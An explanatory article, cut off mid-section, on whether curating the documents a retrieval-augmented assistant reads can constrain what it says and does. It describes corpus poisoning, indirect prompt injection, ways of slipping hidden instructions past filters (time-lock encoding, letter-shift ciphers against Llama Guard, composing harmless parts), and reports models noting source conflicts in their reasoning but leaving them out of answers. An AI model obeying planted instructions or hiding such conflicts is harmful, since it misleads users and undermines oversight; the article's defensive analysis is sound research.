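# Can curating the documents an AI assistant retrieves constrain its behaviour?

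## How documents reach an assistant and what curation can change

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Without documents, a model can state only what its training stored in its parameters. Researchers call this parametric knowledge; a plainer term is trained knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that this knowledge stops growing when training ends and does not include a client's files or a company's product catalogue. A company that wants an assistant for its customers therefore keeps a collection of documents, called the corpus, for the assistant to search. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), nearly every enterprise deployment works this way.

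The operator is the company that deploys the assistant and controls its corpus and instructions. It often controls little else. The model may belong to another firm that does not release the parameters, and many of the documents come from people who wrote them for some other purpose. Curation means deciding which documents enter the corpus, which to remove or correct, and how to label and rank them. Editing a document is much cheaper than retraining a model, so operators have reason to hope that curation can determine what the assistant says and does. How far it can do so depends on how a document reaches the model.

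In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name and basic design. They trained part of the search component together with the model that wrote the answers. Developers now usually take a simpler approach, leaving the model as it is and pasting the retrieved passages into its prompt.

### One question, from corpus to answer

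Suppose a customer asks a shop's help assistant how long she has to return an opened headset. Before she types anything, the system has already cut every document into chunks, because a search needs units of a workable size. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's file-search tool defaults to chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks.

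Splitting documents into chunks can remove context. For example, a chunk that gives 60 days for returns may no longer include the heading that restricted it to unopened goods. *ConTra* (2026) addresses this by training small models to write a short prefix for each chunk that supplies the missing context. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks at several chunk sizes whether the correct answer remains intact after chunking, before any search begins. If the answer is lost at this stage, the quality of the original document no longer matters.

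The system then indexes the chunks. An embedding model turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the customer's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and the retriever returns the *k* closest chunks. Embeddings handle paraphrase well, but many systems also run a keyword search to catch names and product codes, then merge the two lists. A slower, more discriminating reranker then compares the shortlist with the question and reorders it, and the system keeps only the top few chunks.

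The last step before the model answers is to assemble the retrieved passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to remove duplicates, prefer recent or relevant sources, and bundle each passage with its source, web address and date. The model's context is everything it then reads, including the instructions, the question and the retrieved passages.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this final step as a function. With G for the model:

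response = G(instruction, retrieved passages, question)

For a model without retrieval, the middle term drops out, leaving response = G(instruction, question). The corpus appears in neither equation because it affects the response only through the few passages that the retriever and reranker select. With OpenAI's defaults, that means at most 20 chunks of 800 tokens, or 16,000 tokens, however large the corpus is.

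A document can affect an answer only if it is retrieved, so correcting a page that no question ever retrieves has no effect, and neither does adding an excellent page that ranks just below the cutoff. If the operator deletes a bad passage, the next-ranked passage takes its place in the context, and it may be worse. G stays in the formula whatever the operator does with the documents. It includes the model's trained knowledge and the dispositions that pretraining and later training fixed, such as when to refuse and whose instructions to follow.

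In newer systems, the model itself decides when to search. Tang and colleagues use this to distinguish an agent, which chooses at run time whether, what and how often to retrieve, from a fixed pipeline, whose searches a designer schedules in advance. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's customer-support assistant as an agent in this sense. If such an assistant answers without searching, the formula without passages applies and the corpus does not affect that answer.

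### The acts of curation

An operator can do six things to a corpus, and answering the headset question requires most of them. The operator can admit the official returns page, exclude an old forum thread on the same subject, and correct the page when the policy changes. The operator can also attach a provenance label that records where a passage came from and how far to trust it. Either the model reads this label or ordinary code enforces it. Finally, the operator can rank official pages above other material and expire an old page when a new one replaces it.

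*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest written policy of this kind, for an assistant that would help run a particle detector at CERN. The corpus would include only sources that already belong to the experiment's official tools. Experts would give each new document a type, subsystem tags and a validity interval, and would retire superseded procedures or mark them obsolete. The human operator would see an identifier, version and timestamp for each retrieved chunk, and an audit trail would record every change to the corpus. Because this is still a plan, it illustrates careful curation but provides no evidence yet of how well it works.

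When a policy changes from 30 days to 60, the old and new pages are almost equally similar to the question, so a similarity search cannot identify which is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this example and cites a test in which a system that tracked document versions answered 90% of questions correctly, against 58% for plain RAG. *NuggetIndex* (2026) compares several simpler remedies. One restricts the search to a time window, and another indexes only the latest version. A third multiplies each passage's relevance score by exp(−λ × age), so that with λ at 0.01 per day a passage loses half its score in about 69 days. This also lowers the scores of old passages that may still be in force, such as a ten-year-old warranty clause. All these methods depend on correctly recorded dates.

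A correction to a document also takes time to reach the assistant, because the assistant searches an index, which is a processed copy of the documents. The help desk in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which serves scientists depositing protein structures, rebuilds its whole index whenever it detects a change to a source file. Wang and colleagues report that rebuilding one polluted index at LinkedIn would have taken hours, but redirecting questions to a pool of known-safe content cut the recovery to minutes.

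Operators have to build all this themselves. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard pipeline cannot track who wrote a document, detect tampering after the document is added, or record which version informed which answer.

### Who can write to the corpus

How much work curation has to do depends mostly on who can put text where the retriever will find it.

In some corpora, only the operator can add documents. The CERN proposal comes close to this, although its approved sources include selected entries from the staff's electronic logs. In others, such as company wikis, shared drives, support tickets and product reviews, many insiders or customers can write. The operator may know who these people are without having read what they wrote, and a single disgruntled employee is enough to cause trouble. On the open web, anyone can publish a page that an assistant might retrieve. Wikipedia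 is almost as open, despite its editors. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Real assistants mix these sources. A shop's assistant might search the shop's policy pages, customer reviews and the web to answer one question. The least protected source then determines how easily a stranger's text can reach the assistant.

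### What "constrain" can mean

People who say that a curated corpus constrains an assistant may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who say that curation constrains an assistant may mean one of three things. The first is that the corpus determines which facts the assistant states, so if the returns page gives 60 days, the assistant gives 60 days. The second is that the corpus determines what the assistant is willing to do, such as give a customer legal advice about a dispute with the shop. Documents have a less obvious effect here, because even if the corpus omits legal material, the model learned plenty of law in training, which also shaped how readily it uses that knowledge. An operator can also write rules into the documents, but their effect depends on how readily the model follows them. The third is that curation stops outsiders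 from steering the assistant, for instance by posting a review that changes what it tells the next customer.

In practice, it is easy to achieve one of these without the others. A corpus that only the operator can write to may be hard for strangers to influence but still be two years out of date. An assistant may report every policy accurately but still answer questions it should refuse.

### Planted text

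Outsiders have two main ways to steer an assistant through what it reads. Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a corpus so that the assistant gives answers the attacker chose. These documents can contain ordinary false statements and no instructions. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content an assistant will read, so that it obeys the author of that content instead of its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions because the model receives both as text. The US standards agency NIST now includes indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on generative AI, and the OECD summarises that taxonomy in its catalogue of AI policies.

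Corpus poisoning and prompt injection overlap, since an attacker can plant a document that contains instructions. But injected instructions can also arrive in an email or in a web page the user has open, and curating the corpus doesn't stop those.

For text that does come through the corpus, the pipeline gives a natural way to break the risk down:

P(planted text takes effect) = P(admitted) × P(retrieved if admitted) × P(adopted if retrieved)

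This is the chain rule of probability, since a text has to pass each step to reach the answer. Different parts of the system govern the three factors. Admission depends on who has write access and on the operator's checks. Retrieval depends on the retriever, the reranker and what else the corpus holds on the subject, since a planted page has to outrank its competitors. Adoption depends mainly on the model's training, and partly on the instructions and labels around the passage.

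As a hypothetical example, suppose the retriever surfaces a planted page for 80% of the relevant questions and the model adopts its content 90% of the time. If nobody checks the corpus, the attack succeeds on 72% of those questions. A review that catches nine in ten planted pages lowers this to 7.2%. On the open web, where a planted page is almost certain to be admitted, the success rate depends almost entirely on the retriever and the model.

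*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-part structure to study a related problem, in which an attacker gets an assistant to store false memories about its user. It measures storage, retrieval and use separately, partly because a model that rarely stores the false memory leaves too few cases for studying what happens afterwards. This reasoning also applies to an operator's corpus, but the paper's figures do not, because they concern personal memory.

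Many published attack tests measure only adoption, which is how often the model is misled by an altered document placed directly in its context. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, also tested retrieval and reranking, using a product-search corpus. They altered documents that had ranked tenth after reranking, rebuilt the index and ran the search again. About a fifth of the documents dropped out of the retriever's top ten because the alteration had made them a worse match for the question. Tests that skip retrieval therefore tend to overstate the danger, by an amount that varies a lot with the kind of attack. An alteration can also improve a document's chances at one stage and reduce them at another. Crude instructions moved documents sharply up the reranker's list, but those documents survived retrieval only about 59% of the time.

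Curation most directly controls which documents are admitted to the collection, but defence research has mostly focused on other stages. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that begin by planting material before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers it covers focus mainly on that stage.

An operator's own correction goes through the same retrieval process as an attacker's page. The operator can guarantee that a new returns policy is added to the document collection, but the policy must still be usable after it is split into chunks and rank in the top *k* results, and the model has to use it over whatever it learned in training.

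### Comparing the corpus with the model

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues tested how much the documents matter by changing the corpus and keeping the model fixed. They listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the model who held each position, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the index from the other date, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Since the model was the same throughout, the drop of around 60 points came entirely from the documents.

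That effect is large, but the conditions were nearly ideal. Every question had a one-line answer that differed between the two indexes, and Lewis and colleagues had trained their small model to answer from retrieved passages. The result concerns which facts an assistant states and is not evidence about what it is willing to do.

An and colleagues used the opposite design, keeping the corpus fixed and changing the model. They put the same 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, each with the same five Wikipedia paragraphs per question. Retrieval changed behaviour differently from model to model, which the documents alone could not explain.

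Neither design yields a general figure for how much of an assistant's behaviour documents control. Swapping a true corpus for a false one will have a bigger effect than swapping two editions of the same manual, and the effect of swapping models similarly depends on how different they are. If some models rely on documents more than others, the effect of swapping corpora also depends on which model is tested, and only a test that crosses several corpora with several models will reveal this dependence.

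The instruction has to stay fixed as well. In LinkedIn's offline simulation on 100 support conversations, 4.8% to 6.2% of responses from a plain RAG system and two simple agents contained claims that the retrieved articles did not support, compared with less than 0.1% for the full assistant. Wang and colleagues credit explicit constraints that favour retrieved content over the model's own knowledge, which are part of the assistant's design, not its corpus.

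## What theory says a document filter can guarantee

An operator may try to keep planted documents out with a filter, a program that reads each document before it enters the corpus and rejects those that look planted. Suppose 1,000,000 documents are waiting, attackers planted 100 of them, and the filter catches 99% of planted documents while wrongly rejecting 1% of good ones. These rates are made up and fairly generous to the filter.

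On average, 100 × 0.01 = 1 planted document survives. If the filter's misses are independent of each other, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The filter also rejects 1% of the 999,900 good documents, or about 10,000. Since it catches only 99 planted ones, roughly one rejected document in a hundred is an attack, and an employee who wants to recover the good ones has to read every rejected document. Cutting the 63% to 1% would require a filter that catches 99.99% of planted documents, and a stricter filter usually rejects more good ones too.

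The independence assumption matters because, if one attacker writes all 100 documents from the same template, the filter may pass all of them or none. On average one document still gets through, but there is a 99% chance that none do and a 1% chance that all 100 do. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can do better still by testing drafts on it and submitting only those that pass. The 99% catch rate then applies only to earlier attacks. Xu and colleagues see this problem across the defences they survey, many of which look for text that stands out from the rest of the corpus, while newer planted texts are fluent and fit in.

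### Why the survivor's share of the corpus does not matter

If one planted document passes the filter and about 990,000 documents remain, it makes up 0.0001% of the corpus. An assistant that picked five documents at random for each question would retrieve it about once in 200,000 questions.

But the attacker wrote this document to match a particular question, so it competes only with the few pages on the same subject. If it ranks in the top five, it makes up a fifth of the documents the model receives whenever someone asks that question. Adding nine million documents about other subjects would reduce its share of the corpus without changing its rank.

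This also limits the damage, because a page written for one question usually has no effect on the others. Some attackers get around this limit by optimising a small set of texts to rank well for whole families of questions, as Xu and colleagues describe. The filter's mistakes can also make things worse, because the 10,000 good pages it rejected may include the one that would have outranked the planted page, or at least contradicted it.

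### Can any filter be exact?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that, for some rules, better engineering cannot make a 99% filter perfect. They discuss filters on what users type and what models answer, but the reasoning also applies to documents.

The starting point is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. This is because a filter that always judged correctly whether a program is harmful could also be used to decide whether any program M finishes. We could build a new program that runs M silently and then, if M finishes, does something forbidden. The new program would be harmful exactly when M finishes, so the filter's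 verdict on it would tell us whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, when any finite text can turn up, a filter can enforce a rule without error if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a rule such as "admit nothing that would cause harm if someone carried it out" does not, because documents can contain code and step-by-step instructions. When no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many acceptable texts.

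Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real texts and computers, because they are finite. Amer and colleagues show that an exact filter exists for any fixed limit on length, although no general method can construct the filter from that limit. Their proof about harmful messages also requires a reader that carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory, and an assistant that reads documents is not necessarily such a reader.

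The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given mix of texts, a filter can block every forbidden text while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of acceptable ones. Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out 99%, or even 99.99%, accuracy on ordinary documents. But attackers don't draw their texts from the ordinary mix. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the average error rate is.

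For texts of limited length, Glukhov and colleagues offer a different argument, based on codes. If the model can encode its output and the recipient can decode it, any innocent-looking text might encode a harmful one. A filter that doesn't know the code must then allow every text or none. The argument requires the sender and recipient to share a secret that the filter lacks, and a stranger who writes a web page would not normally share one with a shop's assistant.

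### Harm in the combination

The composition argument looks more relevant to retrieval because it doesn't require infinite texts or secret codes. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for the parts of something forbidden in separate conversations and then puts them together. Each part is acceptable, so a filter that checks one part at a time allows them all. Even a filter that allows only two different outputs leaks, because the user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit. They acknowledge that the user has to know how the parts fit together, which can make the attack pointless, since someone who assembles a secret from single letters must already know it.

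An assistant that retrieves several passages at once can combine them to reveal information that no single passage gives away. Suppose a company's corpus includes a staff rota and a customer complaint with the employee's name removed. Each document is harmless alone, but together they identify the employee, and an assistant that retrieves both may well supply the name. A filter that checks documents one by one will not catch this problem.

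Checking combinations of documents instead is infeasible for a large corpus. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs and about 8 × 10^27 sets of five. Most of these combinations will never appear in the assistant's context, but the operator doesn't know in advance which ones will.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a limit on filters by way of cryptography. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solution is

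r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

and p and q are secret primes. Without the primes, a solver has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first by taking its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). In a toy case with p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000, the solver faces a million squarings. The maker reduces the exponent to 16 and gets 2^16 mod 55 = 31 almost at once. (Anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

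An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. A language model makes random choices as it writes, so the attacker can use these bits in place of those choices and have the model write an ordinary text. No fast filter can tell the result from other ordinary text. A model that works backwards from the text to the bits, and has time to solve the puzzle, recovers the instruction and follows it.

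Unlike the argument from codes, this one requires no shared secret, only that the model can afford more computation than the filter. It has other conditions, though:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals.
- Innocent texts vary enough to leave room for the hidden bits.
- The filter has to let nearly all innocent texts through.
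- The attacker can supply text.
- The model behaves in the way the proof needs.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Ball and colleagues build a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that such models exist, so no fast filter can be safe for every possible model. This does not establish whether a given filter fails for a given commercial model. A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a small experiment that makes the result look less remote from practice. A simple letter-shift cipher raised the share of known attack prompts that got past one real filter, Llama Guard, from 34% to 88%. The experiment tested users' prompts, not documents, and for an attack to succeed, the model must also decode the text and comply.

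A document filter can be stronger than a prompt filter, which is small partly because a user is waiting for a reply. Nobody is waiting when a document enters a corpus, so the operator can have a model as strong as the assistant read it. The theorem about inputs then no longer applies, although Ball and colleagues ask who would check a filter that strong.

### A small corpus that only the operator writes to

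Suppose the shop from the earlier example has 200 help pages, all written by its own staff. Most of these assumptions then fail.

An operator can get around undecidability by keeping a list of the 200 approved texts and rejecting everything else. This filter checks exactly whether someone approved a text, but not whether the approval was wise or the text has since gone out of date. Glukhov and colleagues propose a stricter system that can only produce outputs from a small set of templates that people have checked one by one. If the inputs also come from such a set, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, a lookup table can replace the model. A closed corpus gives a weaker guarantee because it restricts only what the assistant can read, leaving it free to write anything.

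The cryptographic argument applies only if an attacker supplies text, and no outsider writes these pages. Even if one did, pages in a fixed format, such as price lists, would leave little room for hidden bits. But the customer still types the question, and the theorem was originally about such prompts, which closing the corpus does not affect. The assumption also holds again if staff paste in a supplier's manual without reading it, because an outsider then wrote part of the corpus.

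Composition remains a problem because it doesn't require an attacker. A corpus of 200 pages has about 2.5 billion possible sets of five, while a corpus of 20 pages has 15,504, which a machine could test one by one. For a corpus in between, a sensible compromise is to check only the sets that real questions retrieve.

So a closed corpus is safer mainly because it contains almost no planted documents, and a filter adds little protection. The filter from the opening example would reject two good pages out of these 200 on average and catch no planted ones.

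### Outvoting the bad passages

An open corpus needs a defence that still works when the filter misses something. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents one called RobustRAG, which does not have to recognise bad passages. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only one of these answers, whatever it contains. The system then combines the answers, ignoring any "I don't know" produced by a passage with nothing relevant.

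With a plain majority vote, the guarantee takes a few lines to derive. The retriever returns k passages, and the attacker gets k′ bad ones among them. These push out the k′ lowest-ranked good passages, so the top k − k′ good ones remain. Among those, let the leading answer have a votes and the runner-up b. The attacker's best move is to give all k′ votes to the runner-up, which then has b + k′. (If there is no runner-up, b is zero and the attacker can back any wrong answer.) The leader still wins if a > b + k′, or

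a − b > k′

The guarantee does not depend on what the bad passages contain, so it holds even against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

Now suppose k = 5 and only two good passages contain the answer, while the other three are irrelevant. The table shows the best case, in which the two useful passages rank above the irrelevant ones.

| Bad passages | Good passages that remain | Correct votes | Planted votes | Outcome |
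|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | The correct answer wins |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | A tie, so no guarantee |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | The planted answer wins |

Even the result in the first row depends on how the passages are ranked. If one of the two useful passages is ranked fifth, a single added bad passage pushes it out and the vote becomes 1 to 1. An attacker who can edit existing pages is more dangerous than one who can only add new ones, because each edit can move a vote from the correct answer to the wrong one. The correct answer's lead, counted across all k original passages, then has to exceed 2k′. In this example, a single edit can produce a tie.

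A filter and a vote work better together than either does alone. Suppose all 100 planted documents from the opening example target this one question, and every one that survives the filter reaches the top five. Without a vote, the chance that at least one bad passage reaches the model is 63%. With a vote, if the two useful passages rank highest among the good ones, the attacker needs at least two survivors, which has a 26% chance. If the top three good passages all held the answer, the attacker would need at least three survivors, and the chance would fall to 8%. These figures again assume that the filter's misses are independent.

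The vote depends on several pages repeating the correct answer, which conflicts with ordinary curation. A tidy corpus states each fact once, on one official page, and many systems remove duplicate passages before the model reads them. That leaves one correct vote, which a single planted page can tie. An operator who relies on voting for protection must keep several independent pages that give the same answer, and update all of them when the answer changes.

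### What the guarantee leaves out

The condition takes k′ as given, and the proof does not limit how many planted passages the retriever returns. When they are as numerous as the useful ones, the guarantee fails. Xiang and colleagues think a small k′ is realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This is less reassuring for an obscure question that only a few pages discuss. Xiang and colleagues suggest first reducing the number of bad passages with a defence at the retrieval stage, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) works at that stage.

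The guarantee protects the leading answer whether or not it is correct. If two outdated pages list a 30-day return period and one current page lists 60 days, the vote goes 2 to 1 for the wrong answer even without an attacker.

Questions that need several passages are another gap. A customer who asks which of two headsets has the longer warranty needs both product pages. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. They also let the model read passages in small groups, which helps it answer but leaves fewer votes. Keeping passages apart stops the harmful combinations behind the composition problem from forming inside the context, but it also stops useful ones.

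Written answers are also harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model writes its final reply from these keywords alone. An attacker can't change whether keywords well above or below the threshold are kept, but can determine whether those just below it are. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues try every combination of the borderline keywords and take the worst reply. If there are too many combinations to try, they count the question as unprotected. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead compares embeddings of combinations of passages and chooses a centre that covers the majority, also with a certified bound.

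An operator needs the clean passages and the correct answer to compute this kind of certificate, so can do it for test questions but not live ones. With one bad passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones.

Finally, the certificate covers only the reply. If the assistant can send emails or issue refunds while it reads a passage, a bad passage may trigger one of these actions before the system counts the votes.

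## Experiments in which documents contradict what the model learned

Even if a passage passes every filter and ranks in the top few, the model may still answer from what it learned in training. To test which one the model follows, researchers take a question it can answer without documents, write a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches. If the passage agreed with the training, researchers couldn't tell which had produced the answer.

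### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made such passages by substitution. In a text about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in World War I. The model still answered Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

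M = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarises the 2021 paper as finding that models ignore the document about 47% of the time, but the figures in that paper vary widely. A model trained on one set of questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, while a model trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. On questions close to the training data, that rate rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

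Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting wrong answers. In one, it claimed that Néma is the capital of France, cited a government website and placed the royal palace there. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, films, books and similar subjects. When ChatGPT saw only passages like this and gave either the passages' answer or the one it had memorised, it followed the passages about 96% of the time (a memorisation ratio of 3.7%). GPT-4 followed them 91% of the time.

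The wording of the false passages explains much of this gap. Substitution changes one name but leaves the rest of the text supporting the old answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, London becomes the capital of the USA but still has the Washington Monument. In their experiments, the same models mostly kept their trained answers when given substituted passages but mostly dropped them when given fluent ones.

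Training also explains some of the gap. Longpre and colleagues had trained their models on question-answering data. On new questions, one model's memorisation ratio was 27.1% when the answer also appeared in that data and 1.5% when it did not. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. A developer can therefore train a model to rely on its documents, but an operator who rents the model cannot.

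Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how a document's wording affects the answers of 31 open models. Replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the document's answer more likely in every model, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19).

Fluent support may not be the only reason models give the false answer. When the researchers put an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, one model (Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters) gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other model families, the same paragraph sometimes lowered the rate, by as much as 39 percentage points. What looks like persuasion by a well-written passage may partly be an effect of length or position.

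### One false sentence and five recent models

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put models in different situations. Sometimes the model sees only a document and a question, sometimes the conversation also includes the answer it learned in training, and sometimes the instructions name the source it should use. The study compares these three "regimes" in 9,970 calls to five models.

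The main experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split equally into three groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. Each question came with one sentence asserting a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In the first condition, the models read the sentence and then the question. In the second, the models first answered the question, and then the user presented the sentence and asked again. In a separate run on 100 questions, the models were told which source to use.

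| Model | Followed the sentence when it came alone | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When given the opposite instruction and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time. The two open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek, obeyed this second instruction much less than the others.

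Once a model had committed to an answer, well-known facts were harder to override. Claude followed the sentence for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the best known, and GPT-5.5 for 95% and 71%. In the study's regression, Claude's odds of following the sentence fell by about 60% with each tenfold increase in a subject's page views. For example, if Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time for one subject, it would do so about 88% of the time for a subject with ten times the views. When the sentence came alone, fame made almost no difference to Claude, which followed it for 98.7% of the best-known subjects. Llama was the exception and followed it for only 72% of these.

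It is less clear that commitment itself caused the drop. When Claude and GPT-5.5 were told in a single message what they had answered earlier, they still followed the sentence 94% and 98% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the model must have given the answer in its own turn for the drop to occur. But the two-turn version also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which the single-message version lacked. That warning could have made the models more cautious even if they had not committed to an answer.

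This study also has a single author. Each distractor was one false sentence, and the questions were mostly about films, books and similar works. The wrong answers were chosen at random from answers of the right type, and a few were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of a living US senator. Without documents, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. But in the single-message version, Claude followed the false sentence for 93% of the questions it had got right without documents and 95% of those it had got wrong, so ignorance does not explain its behaviour. Llama followed it for 57% and 83% respectively.

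In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) first tested five models on 150 questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each one, they wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most tempting wrong option. When given the article, the models chose its answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to what they had learned more often than the others. On a separate benchmark with blatantly false claims, the models usually gave the answer they had learned in training.

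Across all these tests, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning and then left it out of the answer. An operator whose page is right wants the model to adopt the page's answer without comment, but when the page is wrong, the customer usually gets no warning, even from a model that could have answered correctly without the page.

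### What the task asks for

Whether a model should follow a document depends on the model's task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the contradictions the same and varied the task. One task was to copy a sentence from the passage, another was to answer from the passage alone, and a third was to ignore the passage and answer from trained knowledge. In other tasks, the model had to report both views.

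On the trained-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its training, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When it was supposed to use only the passage, it made the opposite mistake of relying on its training, and scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed. Contradictions had little effect on copying.

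The 33.7% is hard to reconcile with the table above, where GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time after an instruction to use its own knowledge. The two results come from different models and different passages. Sun and colleagues took the passages in their plausible condition from existing datasets in which more than one answer has real support, and these are probably much harder to dismiss than a bare assertion. So an operator should not expect an instruction to "use your own knowledge" to stop the assistant from following a page that is convincing but wrong.

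Models can also keep following habits from training when nobody asks them to. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had small Llama models, with at most 8 billion parameters, write Python code, then told them that a function or operator in the code was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using it. They ignored the notice most often when it concerned a basic operator, which Python is very unlikely to retire, so ignoring it may be partly reasonable. Current coding assistants may do better, but anyone who adds new technical documentation should still check the code the assistant writes as well as its answers about the documentation.

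Writing a text from supplied data seems closer to copying. The 2026 study *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* compared texts that models wrote from true and false data. Its main judge, another model called Kimi K3, rated the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With a different judge model, the effect was three to four times as large.

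A model used to grade answers can also face a conflict between a document and what it learned in training. Sun and colleagues found a case in which GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because its advice was false, although the task was to follow the passage and the answer did so. An operator who uses a model to check whether the assistant sticks to the corpus may therefore get misleading scores on the pages that contradict what the grading model learned.

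### Implausible values and confident answers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the document was. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and changed the answer in each source text by different amounts. The replacement numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the replacement names from close variants to jokes.

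In one test, GPT-4o had to say when a US politician became chairman of a House committee. The correct year was 1976, but without a document GPT-4o answered 1975. It answered 1965 when the document gave that year, but 1975 again when the document gave 1899 or 2053. Across the question sets, the further the document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it.
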